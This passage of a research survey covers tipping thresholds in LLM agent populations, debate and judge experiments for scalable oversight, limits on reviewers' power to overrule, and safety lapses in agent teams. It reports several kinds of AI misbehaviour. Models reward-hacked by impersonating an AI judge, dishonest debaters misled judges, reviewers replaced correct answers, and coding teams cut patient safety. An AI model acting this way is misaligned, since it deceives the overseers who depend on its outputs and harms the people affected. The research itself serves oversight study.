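and F(x) is the probability that at least three of five random partners use the new name. With 15% committed, the new name stops spreading at about 20% of the population. With 18% committed, each convert makes further converts likely enough that everyone switches. The critical mass is about 17%.

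Changing the rule slightly, so that agents lean towards one of the names, moves the threshold a long way.

| Partners out of five who must use the new name | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 2 (agents lean towards the new name) | 3% |
| 3 (no leaning) | 17% |
| 4 (agents lean towards the old name) | 40% |

In experiments with people, Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) found a critical mass of about 25%. Theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%.

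### Favoured and disfavoured names

Language models show a much wider range. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave populations of 24 or 48 agents a choice between the letters Q and M. Populations starting without a convention settled on M more often than on Q. The researchers measured how many committed agents it took to overturn an existing consensus on each letter.

| Model | Critical mass against the favoured name | Critical mass against the disfavoured name |
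|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

The 67% is no longer a minority. At the other extreme, populations of Llama 3.1 gave up the disfavoured name without any committed agents.

Testing one agent alone would not have revealed these leanings. On its first choice, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, but all 40 of its populations settled on M. The preference appeared in how agents reacted to experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the names reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

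One objection is that the models may be repeating what they have read about earlier naming games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds by citing the collective preferences and tipping points that the populations produced. The objection is also weakened by the fact that the thresholds varied, since models imitating the published human result would presumably have tipped at about 25%.

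*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, September 2026) extended the measurements to four other models and several sets of names, including words for emotions, colours and shapes. In small populations, the critical mass varied a lot from run to run. As populations grew, it rose or fell, depending on the model and the names, before levelling off. A threshold measured with 20 agents may therefore be a poor guide to a system with thousands.

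Even in very large populations, the size of the committed group needed to overturn a word depended greatly on which word it was. For one pair of words in a population of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3% could overturn the first word, but overturning the second took more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. In a third case, the population abandoned one word spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could bring it back.

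A committed group can sometimes avoid a high threshold by first moving the population to a third name, but fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate name needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. In some cases, making a third name available without promoting it also lowered the threshold. Flint and colleagues treat these routes mainly as a weakness that attackers could exploit, but note that a defender could use them to move a population away from a bad convention.

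### Where the committed agents sit

In the experiments above, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents on networks where each agent could meet only its neighbours. Calling a language model for every interaction would have cost too much, so the simulated agents followed tables of probabilities extracted from four models, including GPT-4o, in earlier work.

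In the most uneven network, a few agents had dozens of connections and about half had only four or five. The median critical mass was 3% with the committed agents in the best-connected positions, 16% with them in random positions and 35% with them in the least-connected positions. In a more even network, the figures were 6%, 13% and 15%.

The number of interactions appears to explain most of this. If each interaction uses a connection drawn at random, an agent with 50 connections takes part in over ten times as many interactions as one with four. In the uneven network, the best-connected 3% of agents, a random 16% and the least connected 35% would each fill about 16% of the places in all interactions. The committed agents need a certain share of interactions, which a small group can reach if its members interact often enough. This suggests that connections give a committed agent influence,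 roughly as capital does for an arbitrageur.

The favoured name was again usually harder to overturn. When every agent could meet every other, GPT-4o populations had a median critical mass of 17% against the favoured name and 10% against the disfavoured one. For QwQ-32B the figures were 43.5% and 23%. Restricting agents to a few neighbours usually made populations easier to tip. Phi-4's critical mass against the disfavoured name fell from 26% to 10% when each agent had only four neighbours. Llama 3.1 was an exception, as its critical mass against the favoured name rose from 24% to 31%.

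### What happens when the committed agents leave

A committed minority may not have to stay for ever. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had populations of 50 agents choose between opposing opinions on 100 topics, from immigration to cats and dogs. At each step, one agent saw everyone else's current opinion and stated its own. Agents earned no points for agreeing. Their choices followed the same kind of S-shaped curve as in Okawa's model of conformity.

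On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents joined the 50 ordinary ones and reversed the population's opinion. The new opinion remained after the stubborn agents left, because each ordinary agent now saw a majority for it. On renewable energy, the population went back to its original opinion after 225 stubborn agents left. For some topics and models, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the population were enough to change its opinion.

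Withdrawing committed agents before a change is complete can let a third option take over. In Flint and colleagues' simulations with three names, this happened in 3–13% of cases.

A committed minority may need fewer members if it has more time. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave most of their populations 30 rounds to switch, so a smaller group might have succeeded in a longer experiment. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents that copied the majority around them, without any language model. When committed agents could move around the network, they converted the whole population in most configurations if the simulation ran long enough.

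### A committed minority with the truth

None of these conventions was correct or incorrect. Q is as good a name as M, and an agent in the naming game gains points for matching its partner, so it makes sense to switch once enough partners have. Most of De Marzo and colleagues' topics were matters of value or taste. The studies therefore measure the effect of persistence, which works for a mistaken minority as well as a correct one, as it did for Moscovici's accomplices who called blue slides green.

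No published experiment appears to have tested whether a committed minority of language models that holds the true answer can tip a population that is wrong. The closest evidence comes from the honest peers in Ko and colleagues' test and the allies in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, but those experiments measured how one agent responded, not whether the consensus changed. The honest traders who faced hostile majorities in prediction markets held the true answer only some of the time, and they could gain money as well as persuade. A direct test would run the same population on questions with known answers, once with committed agents who are right and once with the same number who are wrong.

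The difference between favoured and disfavoured names suggests when a truthful minority might succeed. If most agents would lean towards the truth after seeing it a few times, a true answer might behave like a favoured name, and a handful of persistent agents could be enough to spread it. If the agents share a misconception, the truth would be like a disfavoured name. The committed agents might then have to be a majority, and the population could return to the mistaken answer after they left. An argument that others can check might change the agents' leaning, but the naming game doesn't test this because its agents exchange only names.

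Persistence may also break up a consensus without replacing it. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of the agents stubborn moved the population's average opinion by at most 0.15 but often prevented agreement. Consensus fell from 90.7% of runs to 16.7% for one group of models, and from 100% to none for Llama. That could be a partial success for a truthful minority, because an overseer has more reason to check who is right when agents keep disagreeing than when they all give the same wrong answer.

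## Experiments: judges, checks and the right to overrule

An overseer who sees agents disagree can ask an outside judge to decide who is right. The proofs about honest debaters assume perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes. Experiments measure how often real judges pick the right side.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain that early results depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped weaker judges, partly because the debaters could give them evidence from the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, coding and logic problems, which the judge could see in full but was less able to solve than the debaters. On these problems, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, as Carro, Mester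 and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### A critic whose objection the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who sees the whole problem. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. A critic, running on the same model, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The table compares this with a version that had no critic. The gain is measured on a 100-point score that weights right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

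| Debaters, then judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

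The critic helped three of the five judges, mainly by giving them grounds to reject wrong answers. The other two often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. Their critics were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show which problem kept these judges from benefiting. The first gain in the table is sensitive to the prompt's wording, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

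Further argument made almost no difference. Where the critic helped, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who also read the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. A lone agent that has found an error may therefore need to point it out only once, if the judge will check it.

### Judges who start out wrong

A correct debater is at a disadvantage if the judge already believes the other side. Carro and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 507 people, and also with several language models. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief that favoured the false claim. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three turns each, of at most 100 words.

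Reading a debate raised people's accuracy in choosing between two claims from 41% to 58%. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either claim, did not help. Debate can therefore correct some mistaken judges, but people still chose the false claim 42% of the time. A weighted vote among several people did better, with its accuracy rising from 46% to 65%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one version of the test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

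Letting several AI judges discuss the debate can recreate the original problem. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. This happened even when the correct judge had been more confident. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

### Leaving the disagreement to the experts

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative to debate on 620 expert-level questions, selected so that exactly one of two models was right on each. In standard debate, each model defended its first answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific premise or step on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, could read only the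 question and the transcript and had nothing else to check the models' claims against.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads each model's separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but it did slightly worse than always following the stronger model. An overseer can do that only if they know which model is stronger.

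The judge also had little effect on the result. The two models ended in agreement about 98% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The correct model therefore had to persuade its rival, and some models gave way too easily. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o gave up a right answer about 86% of the time and a wrong one about 87% of the time, so whether it switched was almost unrelated to which model was right. Kimi K2 Thinking was more selective, giving up a right answer 27% of the time and a wrong one 48% of the time.

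With stronger judges, standard debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution for the one pair of models tested. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are honest, and consider the two methods similarly vulnerable if one is dishonest. Disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, because a dishonest model could refuse to concede until its partner gave way, and the judge would then almost certainly accept the false answer.

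### How far behind can the judge be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had 13 models judge one another's debates on 20 questions from each of four tests. The judges read three rounds of argument but saw no source text. On three of the tests, models with higher general ratings were better judges. More capable debaters did not win more often. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters oppose each other.

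"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rates models on a chess-style scale, where a model rated 400 points above another should win about ten of every eleven contests. Across a gap of that size, the paper estimates that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even if models of intermediate ability supervised one another in stages, while a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates for three other oversight games were 9–14%, but an overseer acting at random would almost never win those, so debate's higher figure does not show that it is the better method.

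In an informal experiment described on an AI safety forum, a few fact checks made judges easier to mislead, even though a judge who can look up facts should depend less on its own ability. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, using a description that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

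| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

The larger judge often checked a statement by the honest debater that was broadly true but contained a detail missing from the description. In one case, the description included the payment of a penalty but not whether anyone disputed it. The judge asked whether the penalty had been paid "without dispute" and was told no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

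The first problem came largely from the model answering the checks, which was supposed to reply "not addressed" in such cases. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, while each of the other figures comes from 318. Still, the second problem could affect any judge who checks a few facts without asking whether they decide the question.

### Training agents to debate

The proofs that honest debaters win apply in equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They do not show that training will lead agents to such an equilibrium.

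In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play the prover-estimator debate designed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The prover (Alice) broke down claims about a long text for the estimator (Bob) to assess, and a more capable model checked the last claim in each debate. Guan and Hou conclude that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies".

Their measurements suggest that the agents learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover remained almost identical to its starting model. In one debate after training, the estimator gave every claim a probability close to 50%, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the main one. The debate was uninformative, but it is not evidence that the prover learned to deceive the estimator.

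Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates shallow and the rewards noisy, and that their results do not refute the theory. But the experiment shows that rewarding good estimates is not enough to train a model to make them. An honest agent cannot rely on a proof that assumes a capable opponent or judge if training has produced an incapable one.

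Training worked better in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or declaring the problem flawed. When a second model criticised its answers, its accuracy on new problems took longer to peak but did not decline afterwards.

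### Overruling only with evidence

A judge who can replace any answer can also replace a correct one, as GPT-4o often did when judging He and colleagues' debates. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a limit on that power. A reviewer received a proposal chosen from seven options. The correct choice was the option that did the most good among those that met a fixed requirement. Of the proposals Ali supplied, a third were correct, a third broke the requirement, and a third met it but were not the best.

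Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation always became the decision, while under the evidence gate it became the decision only if the reviewer proved that the proposal broke the requirement and that the replacement met it. For example, if the budget is $10 million and the proposal costs $12 million, the reviewer has to report that cost correctly and name an alternative within budget, and a program checks its figures. Both rules used the same reviews, so any difference in the result came from how much power each rule gave the reviewer.

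The table shows the change, in percentage points, that the gate made to the share of final decisions that were the best available. One set of tasks involved choosing a policy for seven people with different preferences, and the other involved choosing a portfolio of public projects.

| Task and reviewer | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke the requirement | Proposal was acceptable but not best |
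|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral Small 24B | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral Small 24B | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, each reviewer with broad power replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate prevented this by design and blocked almost no useful repairs of broken requirements. But it also blocked every improvement to an acceptable proposal, which was a serious loss on the portfolio tasks. If no portfolio proposals broke the requirement, the gate would give better results only when the share of proposals that were already the best exceeded 46% for Qwen or 68% for Mistral.

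Ali also gave reviewers an explicit choice to keep a proposal, replace it or refer it to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model referred any cases. At least with these two fairly small models, telling a reviewer that it may leave an answer alone is no substitute for limiting its power to overrule.

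The gate protects a lone correct agent whose answer is under review, but it helps a lone correct reviewer only when the designer anticipated the error and wrote it into the requirement.

### Making one agent responsible

Agents cannot correct errors they never look for, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams looked for errors less than agents working alone. In one task, a manager and eight coders, all copies of one Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 28 test patients who had sepsis, and nobody else, would already cost $1,445 per patient.

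Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability therefore did not predict how safely a team of its copies would behave.

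Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to try to fix a harmful result when they found one. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

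Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy combined a named safety lead, who could change any file, with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. A safety lead without the document helped in many cases, but less consistently.

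The safety lead ran on the same model as the other coders, so its advantage was that it had to check for safety problems and could act on them. Neither task had a single correct solution, and a program that treated every patient would have received a perfect safety score. The experiment therefore shows that a lead can make a team more cautious, to about the level of a single agent. It does not show how often a lead with such broad power would overrule colleagues who were right, as Ali's reviewers did.

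### What a lone correct agent has to show

The designs require different things of an agent that is right when the others are wrong. Neither of the last two experiments set one correct agent against a mistaken majority, so applying them to a truthful minority is partly an inference.

| Design | What the agent must show | To whom | Cost or main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic and judge (Elasky and colleagues) | An error that the judge can check | A weaker model | One extra critique; fails if the judge does not check |
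| Debate before people (Carro and colleagues) | A better case, in at most 300 words | A person who may believe the opposite | Up to 600 words to read; people are still often wrong |
| Disagreement resolution (Jiang and colleagues) | Whatever changes the other expert's mind | The other expert | Up to five turns; a mistaken expert can win the same way |
| Evidence gate (Ali) | A broken requirement and a replacement that meets it | A program | One review; blocks all other improvements |
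| Safety lead (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Nothing, if it is the lead | Nobody | A mistaken lead can overrule everyone |

The opening party problem would suit an evidence gate. Its requirement is that both venues cost the same, and a program could confirm that they do at 10 guests and not at 8, no matter how many agents had answered 8. Nobody could write such a requirement in advance for a question like which of two research plans is more promising, so an agent in the minority would have to persuade a judge or already have the authority to decide.

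A designer could also combine the approaches, as Ali suggests, by letting a reviewer act alone on violations it can prove and sending its other proposed changes to a further vote, a person or a more expensive check. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would keep the improvements that the gate blocks without damaging correct answers as much as broad override does.
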